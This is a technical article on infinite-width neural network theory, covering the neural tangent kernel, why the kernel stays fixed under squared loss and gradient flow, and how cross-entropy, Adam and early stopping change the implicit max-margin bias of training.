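# Infinite-width theory of neural networks beyond squared loss and gradient flow

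## The kernel result and its two assumptions

A neural network is a function with adjustable numerical parameters, and training changes those parameters until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Infinite-width theory studies what happens to training as the network's width, the number of units in each hidden layer, grows without limit. Its best-known result, proved by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, is that a wide enough network trained by gradient descent behaves like a kernel method. A kernel method is an older and much simpler kind of model that predicts the output at a new point from a fixed measure of similarity between that point and the training examples. Here, that measure is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. The result is attractive because one can often write a formula for what a kernel method learns, which nobody can do for neural networks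 in general.

The usual textbook version of the kernel result assumes squared loss and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) makes both assumptions in its opening set-up. People who train classifiers and language models instead minimise cross-entropy and take finite steps on random batches of data, mostly using Adam or one of its relatives.

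### Networks, losses and optimisers

Take a fully connected network whose hidden layers all have width n. Each layer multiplies the activations of the layer before by a weight matrix W and applies a nonlinear function σ to the result. In the NTK parametrisation every weight starts as an independent draw from a standard Gaussian, and the layer has an explicit factor 1/√n in front (bias terms left out here):

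h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = (1/√n) W⁽ˡ⁾ σ(h⁽ˡ⁾)

The more common standard parametrisation has no such factor and draws the weights with variance 1/n instead. Both give the same distribution of functions at the start, but the gradients differ. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, work out the difference for one hidden layer, f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢx). In the NTK parametrisation each weight has size about 1 and receives updates of order 1/√n, so no single weight changes much when n is large. In the standard parametrisation, at the same step size, the output weights start at size 1/√n and receive updates of order 1, and the kernel at initialisation grows in proportion to n. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, prove the kernel result for the standard parametrisation too, provided the step size shrinks like 1/n to offset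 this growth. Other scalings lead to other limits. Under the maximal update parametrisation (μP), for example, every layer learns features.

The network's output f(x) is a vector of k numbers; for a classifier these are the logits, one per class. Stack the outputs on all N training inputs into one long vector f. The loss C(f) depends on the parameters θ only through f, and its gradient with respect to f is the error signal. For the squared loss with targets y,

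C(f) = ½ Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖², ∇C(f) = f − y.

For cross-entropy, let pᵢⱼ be the target probability of class j for example i, and let the softmax function s turn logits into probabilities, sⱼ(z) = exp(zⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zₗ). Then

C(f) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log sⱼ(f(xᵢ)), ∇C(f) = s(f) − p.

The targets are usually one-hot, meaning 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The squared-loss error signal can be arbitrarily large, but it is zero at the finite output f = y. The cross-entropy error signal has length at most √2 per example, but with one-hot targets no finite logits make it zero, because softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1. On separable data, the logits of the linearised model therefore keep growing, logarithmically in time.

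Write L(θ) for the loss as a function of the parameters, η for the step size (or learning rate) and g for a gradient of L. The optimisers that matter here, with formulas as in the review by Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, except that the review describes Adam in words, are:

- Gradient descent: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), with the gradient over the whole training set.
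- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD): the same update, with the gradient over a small random batch of examples.
- Momentum: vₜ₊₁ = βvₜ + gₜ and θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηvₜ₊₁, so that past gradients keep contributing with weight β < 1.
- Adam: mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ and vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ², then θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε). The square, the root and the division act on each parameter separately. The hats mark a correction for starting the averages at zero: m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ).

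AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the adaptive step, is a common default for large models. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as η goes to zero and the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/η. It follows the differential equation θ′ = −η∇L(θ). The η in this equation only sets the unit of time.

### From parameters to outputs

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of all the training outputs with respect to all the parameters. Applying the chain rule once gives the motion of the parameters, and applying it again gives the motion of the outputs:

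θ′ = −η Jᵀ∇C(f)

f′ = Jθ′ = −η JJᵀ∇C(f) = −ηK∇C(f)

The matrix K = JJᵀ is the empirical NTK. Its entry for inputs x and x′ is the inner product of the output's parameter gradients at x and x′, and it measures how much a gradient step on x′ shifts the output at x. For an input x outside the training set X, the same calculation gives f′(x) = −ηK(x, X)∇C(f).

This derivation does not use squared loss, but it relies on gradient flow twice. In the first line, the parameters move exactly along the negative gradient, which gives the factor Jᵀ. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient, so the product JJᵀ does not appear. In the second line, f′ = Jθ′ is exact only for infinitely small steps, and a finite step adds a term for the curvature of f.

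What makes the equation hard to solve is that K depends on θ and so changes as training goes on. At infinite width two things happen to it. First, K at initialisation stops being random. In the one-hidden-layer example it is an average over n independent units, and by the law of large numbers it converges to

K∞(x, x′) = E[σ(wx)σ(wx′) + a²σ′(wx)σ′(wx′)xx′], with a and w standard Gaussians.

For deeper networks Jacot and colleagues give a layer-by-layer recursion, and the limit depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance at initialisation. This limit is the NTK proper. Second, K hardly moves during training. If it did not move at all, the network would be identical to its linearised model,

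f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + J₀(x)(θ − θ₀),

the first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters θ₀. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, point out that the two properties are equivalent: the tangent kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its parameters. The model is still nonlinear in x.

With K fixed and squared loss, the output equation becomes f′ = −ηK(f − y). It is linear, and its solution is

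f(t) = y + exp(−ηKt)(f(0) − y).

Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training set, and the error along it shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue. These rates can differ widely. On a batch of 512 MNIST handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. If time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the error along the first pattern halves in about 15 units of time and along the second in about 640. The first pattern is close to a constant function, which explains most of the gap. Jacot and colleagues suggest that stopping training early lets the network fit the patterns with large eigenvalues and leave out those with small ones, which tend to be noisier.

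At a new point x, and after unlimited time, the prediction is

f(x, ∞) = K(x, X)K⁻¹y + [f(x, 0) − K(x, X)K⁻¹f(0)].

The first term is unregularised kernel regression. The bracket is what remains of the random initial function. It vanishes on the training points but not between them, so two networks with different random initialisations still differ there. At infinite width under squared loss, the k outputs also do not interact, so the network behaves like k separate single-output networks. Under cross-entropy, the equation f′ = −ηK(s(f) − p) has no closed-form solution in general (Lee and colleagues integrate it numerically), and the softmax couples the classes.

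### Why the kernel stays fixed

All of this depends on K staying constant throughout training. The argument that it does has two parts, one about the network and one about the training.

The half about the network concerns how much K changes per unit of distance that the parameters travel. Liu and colleagues trace this change to the second derivatives of f. In their simplest example, the hidden weights wᵢ are trainable and the output weights vᵢ are fixed at ±1. The gradient with respect to the wᵢ has n entries of order 1/√n, so its norm is of order 1. The matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, because no two hidden units interact, with entries vᵢσ″(wᵢx)x²/√n. Its norm is the size of its largest entry, which is of order 1/√n. Deep networks have the same scaling, up to logarithmic factors, in a ball of any fixed radius around θ₀. In that ball, ‖J‖ ≤ A, and J changes by at most B/√n per unit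 of distance, where A and B do not depend on the width.

The constancy of the kernel is a property of the model, whatever the loss or the optimiser, but it requires a linear output layer. Liu and colleagues show that the kernel is no longer constant if the network's last operation is nonlinear, as softmax is. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating the softmax as part of the loss, so that the kernel is that of the logits. The formulas above use the same convention.

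The half about training must show that the parameters stay inside such a ball. The argument follows the all-time proof of Lee and colleagues, with simplified constants. Let r = f − y be the error, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel K∞ on the training inputs. The argument requires λ > 0, which Jacot and colleagues prove for inputs on the unit sphere and any non-polynomial nonlinearity. The radius of the ball is R = 3A‖r(0)‖/λ. The initial outputs are approximately Gaussian with a variance that does not grow with n, so with high probability ‖r(0)‖ and R have bounds that do not depend on the width.

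1. While the parameters remain within distance R of θ₀, and for n large enough, the smallest eigenvalue of K(t) is at least λ/2. This follows from the curvature bound alone and uses neither assumption.
2. The error decays exponentially. Its squared norm satisfies d/dt ½‖r‖² = −η rᵀKr ≤ −(ηλ/2)‖r‖², hence ‖r(t)‖ ≤ exp(−ηλt/2)‖r(0)‖. This step uses squared loss, because the error signal has to be r itself, and it uses gradient flow for the time derivative.
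3. The integral of the error over all time is finite, at most 2‖r(0)‖/(ηλ). Squared loss is at work again here, through the exponential rate. A signal that decayed like 1/t would also go to zero, but its integral would be infinite.
4. The parameters travel a bounded distance. Their speed is η‖Jᵀr‖ ≤ ηA‖r‖, so the whole path has length at most 2A‖r(0)‖/λ. This uses gradient flow, and in particular the fact that the speed is proportional to the error signal. It uses squared loss only through step 3.
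5. The kernel changes by at most 2A · (B/√n) · 2A‖r(0)‖/λ, which is of order 1/√n. Neither assumption enters.
6. The path length in step 4 is less than R. If the parameters ever left the ball there would be a first moment at which they did so, and up to that moment steps 1 to 4 would hold and would put them strictly inside it. So they never leave, and the bounds hold for all time. The "first moment" relies on a continuous path, that is, on gradient flow; with finite steps an induction over steps does the same job.

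Lee and colleagues then compare the differential equations for the network and its linearised model, and find that the two models' outputs on any test point differ by at most order 1/√n, uniformly over all time.

Each weight moves only by order 1/√n during training, but the parameter vector as a whole moves a distance of order 1 however wide the network is, since the output has to change by a finite amount and the gradient has bounded length. Liu and colleagues are therefore right to object to the summary that "the weights barely move". The kernel stays fixed because the network is nearly linear over the whole region that the parameters cross.

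Measurements agree with the theory and suggest that the bound is loose. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of depth 4 at widths of 500 and 10,000 for 200 steps. The kernel visibly inflated in the narrower network and stayed almost fixed in the wider one. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 2¹⁷ steps (about 131,000). As the width n grew, the relative change in the kernel shrank at a rate closer to 1/n than to the bound's 1/√n.

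Gradient flow is much easier to remove as an assumption than squared loss. Lee and colleagues prove the same result for ordinary gradient descent, with a geometric series in place of the exponential, as long as the step size stays below a threshold set by the kernel's eigenvalues. Step 2, however, relies on squared loss for the identity ‖∇C‖² = 2C, which makes the loss fall at a rate proportional to itself. For cross-entropy with one-hot labels, ‖∇C‖² shrinks like C² near a good fit, so the loss and the error signal both fall roughly like 1/t, and step 3 fails.

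### What the 2018 theorem covers

Given that failure, one might expect the original theorem to exclude cross-entropy. It does not. Jacot and colleagues assume a fully connected network in the NTK parametrisation, with a nonlinearity that is Lipschitz (its slope is bounded) and twice differentiable with bounded second derivative. The parameters follow

θₚ′(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₚ · dₜ(xᵢ),

where dₜ is any "training direction", a vector for each training example at each time. For gradient flow on a cost, dₜ is minus the error signal (they average over examples, where the formulas above sum). Write ‖dₜ‖ for its root-mean-square size over the training set. Their theorem is then:

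*For any T such that the integral of ‖dₜ‖ from 0 to T stays stochastically bounded as the hidden widths go to infinity, the empirical NTK converges to K∞ ⊗ Id, uniformly for t between 0 and T. In this limit the outputs follow the kernel equation with the constant kernel K∞ ⊗ Id.*

"Stochastically bounded" means that for any probability below 1, a single bound holds with at least that probability at every sufficiently large width. The symbol ⊗ Id means that the kernel is the same for every output and zero between different outputs. For simplicity, Jacot and colleagues take the widths to infinity one layer at a time in their proof, whereas Lee and colleagues let all the widths grow together.

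The theorem allows any convex cost, and Jacot and colleagues name cross-entropy as one example. It does not actually use convexity, and the direction dₜ may even come from a second network, as in adversarial training. Squared loss meets the condition because its error norm only decreases. Cross-entropy meets it because its error signal is bounded, so the integral up to T is at most √2·T. Golikov and colleagues restate the theorem for any continuously differentiable, Lipschitz loss, with convergence at each fixed time. Read literally, that version covers cross-entropy but excludes squared loss, whose gradient is unbounded.

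Convexity is used only in a separate remark that a function trained under a fixed positive-definite kernel, on a convex cost bounded from below, converges to a global minimum. This is too strong for one-hot cross-entropy, where the cost approaches its lower bound of zero but no finite function attains it, so f has no minimum to converge to.

The theorem's main restriction is that T is finite and fixed before the width goes to infinity. The theorem therefore gives no control over a network of fixed width that trains indefinitely. The six steps handle that case, but they fail there for cross-entropy. Plenk and colleagues could write in 2026 that NTK theory is "largely restricted to regression losses", eight years after a theorem that allowed other losses, because they are concerned with the kernel over all of training. The theorem also assumes continuous time and updates linear in dₜ, so it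 covers neither finite steps nor Adam.

When cross-entropy and practical optimisers replace squared loss and gradient flow, it is unclear whether the kernel still stays fixed, and for how long. Where it does, we also need to know what the fixed-kernel model learns, because the regression formula above applies only to squared loss and cross-entropy has no finite solution. Both answers may depend on the optimiser, since Adam changes the equation for the outputs as well as the speed of training.

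## Cross-entropy training of a linearised network

Suppose that the kernel does stay fixed, so that the network is exactly its linearised model, and that only the loss changes. Under gradient flow with cross-entropy, the training outputs follow

f′ = −ηK(s(f) − p).

Under squared loss, the equation splits into separate scalar equations, one per eigenvector of K. Softmax prevents this because it acts on each example separately while K mixes the examples, and no single change of coordinates simplifies both. The error along one eigenvector shrinks at a rate that depends on the current errors along all the others, so f(t) has no general formula.

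### Kernel logistic regression

With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the difference f between the two logits. For a label y = ±1, it equals the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yf)). The error signal is −y/(1 + exp(yf)), and its size is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class.

The linearised model is f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + φ(x)·w, where w = θ − θ₀ is the parameter displacement and the feature vector φ(x) is the gradient of the network's output at initialisation. Training this model on the logistic loss is logistic regression with φ(x) in place of x. Gradient descent uses the features only through the inner products φ(x)·φ(x′) = K(x, x′), so the method is kernel logistic regression. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) states the theory of logistic regression directly for a linear model on such features.

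The theorems for linear classifiers assume separable data and no offset f₀. Neither assumption is restrictive when K is positive definite on the training inputs. The linear model can then produce any outputs on those inputs, so every labelling is separable, including a random one. For the same reason, some w₀ satisfies φ(xᵢ)·w₀ = f₀(xᵢ) at every training input. The offset therefore only changes the starting point of training, and the main theorem holds for any starting point.

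### One training point

One case has a solution that is nearly explicit. Take a single training point with kernel value 1, label +1, f(0) = 0 and η = 1. The logistic loss gives f′ = 1/(1 + eᶠ). Multiplying through by 1 + eᶠ and integrating gives

f + eᶠ = t + 1.

Squared loss with target 1 gives f = 1 − e⁻ᵗ.

| Time t | f, logistic loss | Probability of the correct class | f, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
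| 1 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.90 | 0.99995 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.999999 | 1 |

Training with squared loss is over by about t = 10. Under the logistic loss, the logit f grows without bound, but only like log t, so doubling it requires squaring the training time. Reaching f = 20 takes about 485 million units of time.

The losses differ much less early in training. For small f, 1/(1 + eᶠ) is close to 1/2 − f/4, which is the error signal of a squared-loss regression towards the target 2 at a quarter of the speed. The long tail appears only once the model is fairly confident.

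The example also shows why the proof that the kernel stays fixed for all time fails for cross-entropy. The integral of the error signal over time is f, which grows without bound. Since the feature vector has length 1, f is also the distance the parameters have travelled, whereas squared loss moves them a total distance of 1.

### The max-margin limit of gradient descent

If the outputs grow forever, the question of what the model finally learns has to be about direction. Multiplying w by a positive constant leaves every predicted class unchanged (ignoring f₀), so only w/‖w‖ matters for classification. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on any separable dataset gradient descent on the logistic loss behaves as

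w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector w such that yᵢ w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i.

The vector ŵ is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, which picks the separating boundary with the largest margin in the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows at most like log log t. The theorem holds for every starting point and every constant step size below a threshold that depends on the data, so it does not require infinitely small steps.

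The idea of the proof is that the logistic loss of a point with a large margin is close to exp(−yf), so its contribution to the gradient falls exponentially with its margin. As w grows, the points with the smallest margin, which are the support vectors, come to dominate the gradient. Every further update is then a positive combination of their feature vectors, each multiplied by its label, and w ends up pointing along such a combination. That is the optimality condition for ŵ. The growth is logarithmic because if w = ŵ log t, the support vectors have margin log t, and the gradient on them is of order exp(−log t) = 1/t, which is the rate of change of log t.

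In kernel terms, the limiting classifier is

f̂(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 for points that are not support vectors.

Kernel regression on labels ±1, starting from a zero function, finds the shortest w for which yᵢ w·φ(xᵢ) equals 1, whereas the support vector machine only requires it to be at least 1. This difference can change the predicted class. For example, suppose two training points have label +1 and kernel values K(x₁, x₁) = 1, K(x₂, x₂) = 4 and K(x₁, x₂) = 1.5. Regression gives them the coefficients 1.43 and −0.29, because the second output must be exactly 1. The max-margin solution has coefficients 1 and 0 and gives a second output of 1.5. At a new point whose kernel values with the two are 0.1 and 1, regression predicts −0.14 and the max-margin classifier predicts 0.1.

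If all the training points are support vectors, every constraint holds with equality and the two losses lead to the same classifier. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, note that this is common in high-dimensional problems. The choice of loss can then greatly change the size of the outputs without changing the final decisions.

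Under squared loss, the random initial function permanently affects the network's predictions between the training points. Under cross-entropy, its contribution stays roughly constant while the learned part grows like log t, so the learned part eventually determines the predicted class wherever f̂(x) is not zero. But log t is only 13.8 at t = 1,000,000, so the initial function may still determine the class where f̂(x) is small.

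Soudry and colleagues show a similar result for more than two classes. For almost every separable dataset and a small enough step size, gradient descent on cross-entropy gives class vectors w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t plus a bounded remainder. The ŵ_k minimise Σₖ‖w_k‖² subject to the correct class scoring at least 1 higher than every other class on every training point. The classes therefore interact in the final classifier, whereas under squared loss the outputs train independently.

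Convergence to this limit is slow. The training loss falls like 1/t, but the direction of w and the margin approach their limits only like 1/log t, so halving the remaining error in direction requires squaring the number of steps. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that with a fixed step size, no other loss in a large family converges faster than the usual exponentially tailed ones. For the exponential loss, they improve the rate to log t/√t by increasing the step size to compensate for the vanishing gradient. Losses with heavier tails may not lead to the max-margin classifier.

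The slow growth of w also makes the test loss misleading. If the limiting classifier misclassifies even one validation point, the loss on that point grows in proportion to log t, although the error rate may be improving. Soudry and colleagues observed this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, yet the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The network was not linearised, so the theorem does not explain these numbers, although they changed in the direction it predicts.

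### Time scales at the start of training

The max-margin theorem is about the far end of training. For the beginning, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020), in *Temperature check*, derived two time scales that depend on the softmax temperature. The temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax. Write b for its inverse, so that softmax receives Z = bf. One factor of b enters through the gradient of the loss and a second one through the change from f to Z, so with a fixed kernel

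Z′ = −ηb²K(s(Z) − p).

Two linearised networks at different temperatures therefore follow the same curve if they start from the same Z and have the same effective learning rate ηb². In the one-point example, Z + e^Z = ηb²t + 1.

The time before the logits change appreciably is

τ_z ∼ ‖Z₀‖/(ηb²),

where Z₀ is the initial value of Z on the training set. (A factor involving the kernel and the initial error signal varies only mildly.) The reason is that the cross-entropy error signal is bounded, so Z moves at a bounded speed, and a network that starts with large logits takes a time proportional to their size to undo them. Under squared loss a larger initial error produces a proportionally larger signal, and this delay does not occur.

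The time before changes in the kernel start to matter is

τ_nl ∼ 1/(ηb).

By the time the network leaves the linear regime, Z has moved by an amount of order b. A network with large b can therefore learn most of the task while it is still close to linear, whereas one with small b leaves the linear regime before its predictions have changed much. This is because the kernel changes with the distance that the parameters travel, and with a large b, a small change in the raw logits f is enough to make the predictions confident.

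Agarwala and colleagues checked both scalings numerically and then tuned real networks. For wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was proportional to 1/b. With this choice, τ_nl is the same number of steps at every temperature. They take this to suggest that a well-tuned learning rate brings in nonlinear effects as early as stability allows. The best values of b lay between 0.01 and 10, depended on the architecture and were often far from the usual value of 1. Using the standard softmax therefore does not by itself determine whether a given network is in the kernel regime.

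### Adam and a different margin

Under gradient descent, the updates shrink with the error signal. Adam's update is η m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε), where ε is a small stabilising constant. If ε is negligible and the gradient changes slowly, m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε) is close to +1 or −1 for each parameter, so every parameter moves by about η however small the error is. In the one-point example with a single parameter, an idealised version of Adam that uses only the sign of the gradient gives f = t. It reaches f = 13.8 at t = 13.8, whereas gradient flow takes about a million units of time.

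Sign updates also change the direction of training. Suppose the only training point has features φ = (2, 1) and label +1, and w starts at zero. Gradient descent moves w along (2, 1), whereas sign updates move it along (1, 1). A new point with features (1, −1.5) gets the output 0.5 from w = (2, 1) and −0.5 from w = (1, 1), so the two methods put it in different classes.

The vector (1, 1) has the largest margin if one measures the size of w by its largest entry in absolute value, the ℓ∞ norm. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that this is the general rule for Adam without the stabilising constant. For full-batch Adam on separable data with the logistic loss, the margin relative to the ℓ∞ norm converges to the largest possible value:

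minᵢ yᵢ w(t)·xᵢ / ‖w(t)‖∞ → max over ‖w‖∞ ≤ 1 of minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ.

The theorem assumes β₁ ≤ β₂, step sizes that decrease to zero but have an infinite sum, and an initial gradient with no zero entries. With step sizes proportional to t⁻ᵃ, the gap to the maximum margin closes at a polynomial rate when a is below 1. The rate is fastest at a = 2/3, where it is roughly t^(−1/3), and slows to 1/log t at a = 1. In an earlier simulation by Soudry and colleagues, Adam had not reached the ℓ2 max-margin classifier after two million epochs.

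Sign updates change more than the margin, because the kernel no longer determines the classifier. The ℓ2 classifier is a combination of kernel functions K(x, xᵢ), so it depends on the features only through the kernel. Under sign updates, the prediction in the one-point case is proportional to Σₖ sign(φₖ(x₁))φₖ(x), which depends on the individual entries of φ. Two linearised networks with identical kernels can therefore give different classifiers under Adam. At infinite width, a nonlinear map called the neural tangent operator replaces the kernel.

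#### The stabilising constant

Zhang and colleagues leave out ε because training in practice seldom runs until the gradients are as small as ε's default value of 10⁻⁸. If it did, ε would dominate the denominator, and Adam would turn into gradient descent with momentum and converge to the ℓ2 classifier, as earlier theorems for Adam with positive ε had shown. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out when this change happens for step sizes proportional to t⁻ᵃ.

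For a between 1/3 and 1, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps of order

(log(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)).

At that moment the classifier is still close to the best ℓ∞ margin. The number of steps needed to come within a fixed distance of the best ℓ2 margin is a power of 1/ε. With a = 1/2 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the first stage takes about 340 steps, up to constants, and the second takes some power of 10⁸, with an exponent that Fan and Szepesvári do not determine. For a = 1, the number of steps is polynomial in 1/ε for the first stage and exponential in 1/ε for the second.

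The gap between the two times is large because w already has length of order log(1/ε) when the updates become gradient-like. Changing its direction then requires a displacement of similar length, and gradient-like updates on separable data add length only logarithmically in time. The ℓ2 limit is therefore correct for any positive ε but may be irrelevant to any practical run. The analysis covers full-batch training with sufficiently small ε and requires the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ solutions to differ.

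#### The learning-rate schedule

The results in both of these papers require decaying step sizes. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) covers constant and growing step sizes, with η(t) proportional to t^α and ε = 0. It considers models that are homogeneous of degree L, meaning that multiplying all the parameters by z multiplies the output by z^L. A linear model has L = 1, and a ReLU network without biases has L equal to its depth. The analysis treats Adam in continuous time and assumes that training reaches a positive margin and drives the loss to zero.

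| Schedule | Linear model (L = 1) | Three-layer network (L = 3) | What Adam maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | α < 0 | α < −2/3 | ℓ∞ margin |
| Intermediate | 0 ≤ α ≤ 1/2 | −2/3 ≤ α ≤ −1/6 | ℓ∞ margin, if the gradient's direction converges to a vector without zero entries |
| Fast | α > 1/2 | α > −1/6 | A weighted ℓ2 margin whose weights depend on the run |

(For L above 1, "maximises" means only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum. The ℓ∞ results also assume that the direction of the parameters converges.)

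The regimes arise because Adam's average of squared gradients can shrink by at most a factor β₂ per step, however small the new gradients are. On a fast schedule, the gradients shrink so quickly that the early ones permanently dominate this average. Up to a common factor, the denominator then stays fixed at values that depend on the start of training, and Adam becomes momentum gradient descent with a fixed multiplier for each parameter. On deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi prove that no squared norm or other nonconstant convex function describes the limit for every run. They also show that, for every schedule that is fast or inside the intermediate range, the loss is multiplied by √β₂ per step to leading order. With β₂ = 0.999, it falls by a factor of e about every 2,000 steps.

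For a linearised network, a weighted ℓ2 margin would again give a kernel method, with a kernel that weights each parameter's contribution by its frozen rate. But a linear model needs a learning rate that grows faster than √t to reach this margin, which is not done in practice. A constant rate falls on the edge of the intermediate regime, where the ℓ∞ result depends on the extra condition on the gradient. In a network with more than two layers, the same constant rate falls in the fast regime. The linearised model and the network it approximates can thus have different limits under the same optimiser and schedule, because linearising changes L from the depth to 1.

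Gronich and Vardi tested the theory on three-layer ReLU networks that classified 1,024 MNIST digits as even or odd. As predicted, the fastest-decaying schedule gave the largest ℓ∞ margin, while slowly decaying and constant schedules gave small margins. Through most of training, runs with ε = 10⁻⁸ had margins similar to those of runs with ε = 0.

Adam's implicit bias also depends on batch size. With one example per step, the denominator averages the squares of single-example gradients, not the square of the average gradient, so the ratio no longer reduces to a sign. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs datasets on which this version of Adam converges to the ℓ2 max-margin classifier. In general, the margin it maximises depends on the data. Signum, a momentum method that uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, keeps the ℓ∞ limit at any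 batch size. The claim that Adam maximises the ℓ∞ margin therefore applies to large batches, a negligible ε and a suitable schedule.

### Early stopping

Training usually stops long before it reaches any of these limits, which often helps when labels are noisy. A model with more parameters than examples can separate its training data even when the classes overlap in the population, and the max-margin classifier then also fits the noise.

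Wu and colleagues studied this case for gradient descent on the logistic loss. The features are Gaussian, possibly in infinitely many dimensions, and the labels are drawn at random from a true logistic model w*. If training stops at a suitable time, the logistic loss on new data converges to the best possible value as the number of examples n grows. The classifier is therefore consistent, meaning that its error rate approaches the lowest achievable one, and calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities approach the true ones. This holds for every problem in their class, even when the parameters outnumber the examples.

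The argument rests on an inequality that holds for every comparison vector u. Write C for the average training loss, and let gradient descent start at zero with a small enough step η:

‖w_t − u‖²/(2ηt) + C(w_t) ≤ C(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

If gradient descent stops at the first step where the training loss falls to C(u), the loss one step earlier was still at least C(u), so the inequality puts w within ‖u‖ of u. The stopped classifier fits the data as well as u does, and its norm is not much larger. Choosing u close to the true parameter gives the result. The inequality also relates early stopping to explicit regularisation. Gradient descent stopped at time t and the minimiser of the loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ = 1/(ηt), point within 45 degrees of each other, and the ratio of their norms is between 0.585 and 3.415.

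Without early stopping, the predicted probabilities go to 0 or 1 everywhere. Wu and colleagues prove that the logistic loss on new data then grows without bound and that the calibration error stays above a positive constant. For at least one class of problems in which few features matter, every classifier that fits all n training labels also has an excess error rate of at least order 1/√(log n). Such a classifier needs a number of examples exponential in 1/δ² to reduce its excess error to δ, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many.

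The best stopping time depends on the unknown w*, so the theorem shows what an ideally tuned run can do but gives no stopping rule. The Gaussian features are also an idealisation, since a network's gradient features are not Gaussian. But the conclusion extends to at least one other data model. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) considers two Gaussian clusters with some labels flipped. It shows that suitably stopped gradient descent matches the best rate any classifier can achieve, for several kinds of covariance, and that linear classifiers fitting every label can again need exponentially more examples.

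The bound on the error rate applies to every classifier that fits all the labels, including kernel regression trained to convergence on squared loss. The damage to the predicted probabilities is specific to cross-entropy, because the outputs of kernel regression converge to finite values instead of growing without bound.

Squared loss also allows a much sharper analysis, because the whole training path has a formula. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, used this formula to compute the error at every moment of kernel gradient flow. In their model, the inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and n and d grow in a fixed ratio. A fixed fraction of the labels is random, and the rest follow a linear rule. The kernel has a linear part of strength μ₁², which can learn the rule, and a higher-order part of strength μ⋆², which helps fit individual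 training points but contributes almost nothing to predictions elsewhere.

In the limit of long training, the formulas reduce to those of linear ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the weights) with penalty μ⋆²/μ₁². The higher-order part of the kernel therefore acts as built-in regularisation. If it is too weak, the test error falls and then rises, so stopping early helps. If it is too strong, the test error falls throughout training, but the final classifier is worse than another kernel would give. At the strength exactly between these cases, fitting every label, including the random ones, gives the lowest test error over all kernels in the family and all stopping times.

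This is consistent with the work of Wu and colleagues, who study how quickly the error approaches the optimum as the number of examples grows. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová fix the ratio of examples to dimensions, so the error stays above zero at any stopping time, and they ask only which time is best. Nobody has an equally exact phase diagram for kernel logistic regression, where the training path has no formula. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that large, deep convolutional networks gained almost nothing from early stopping, and they saw the same pattern with cross-entropy. They do not explain how those networks learn such favourable features.

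### Whether a real network stays linearised

The analysis above assumes a fixed kernel. As Lee and colleagues point out, this assumption holds exactly if only the output layer is trained, because the network is then linear in its trainable parameters. If all layers are trained, analysing the linearised model cannot show how long the approximation lasts.

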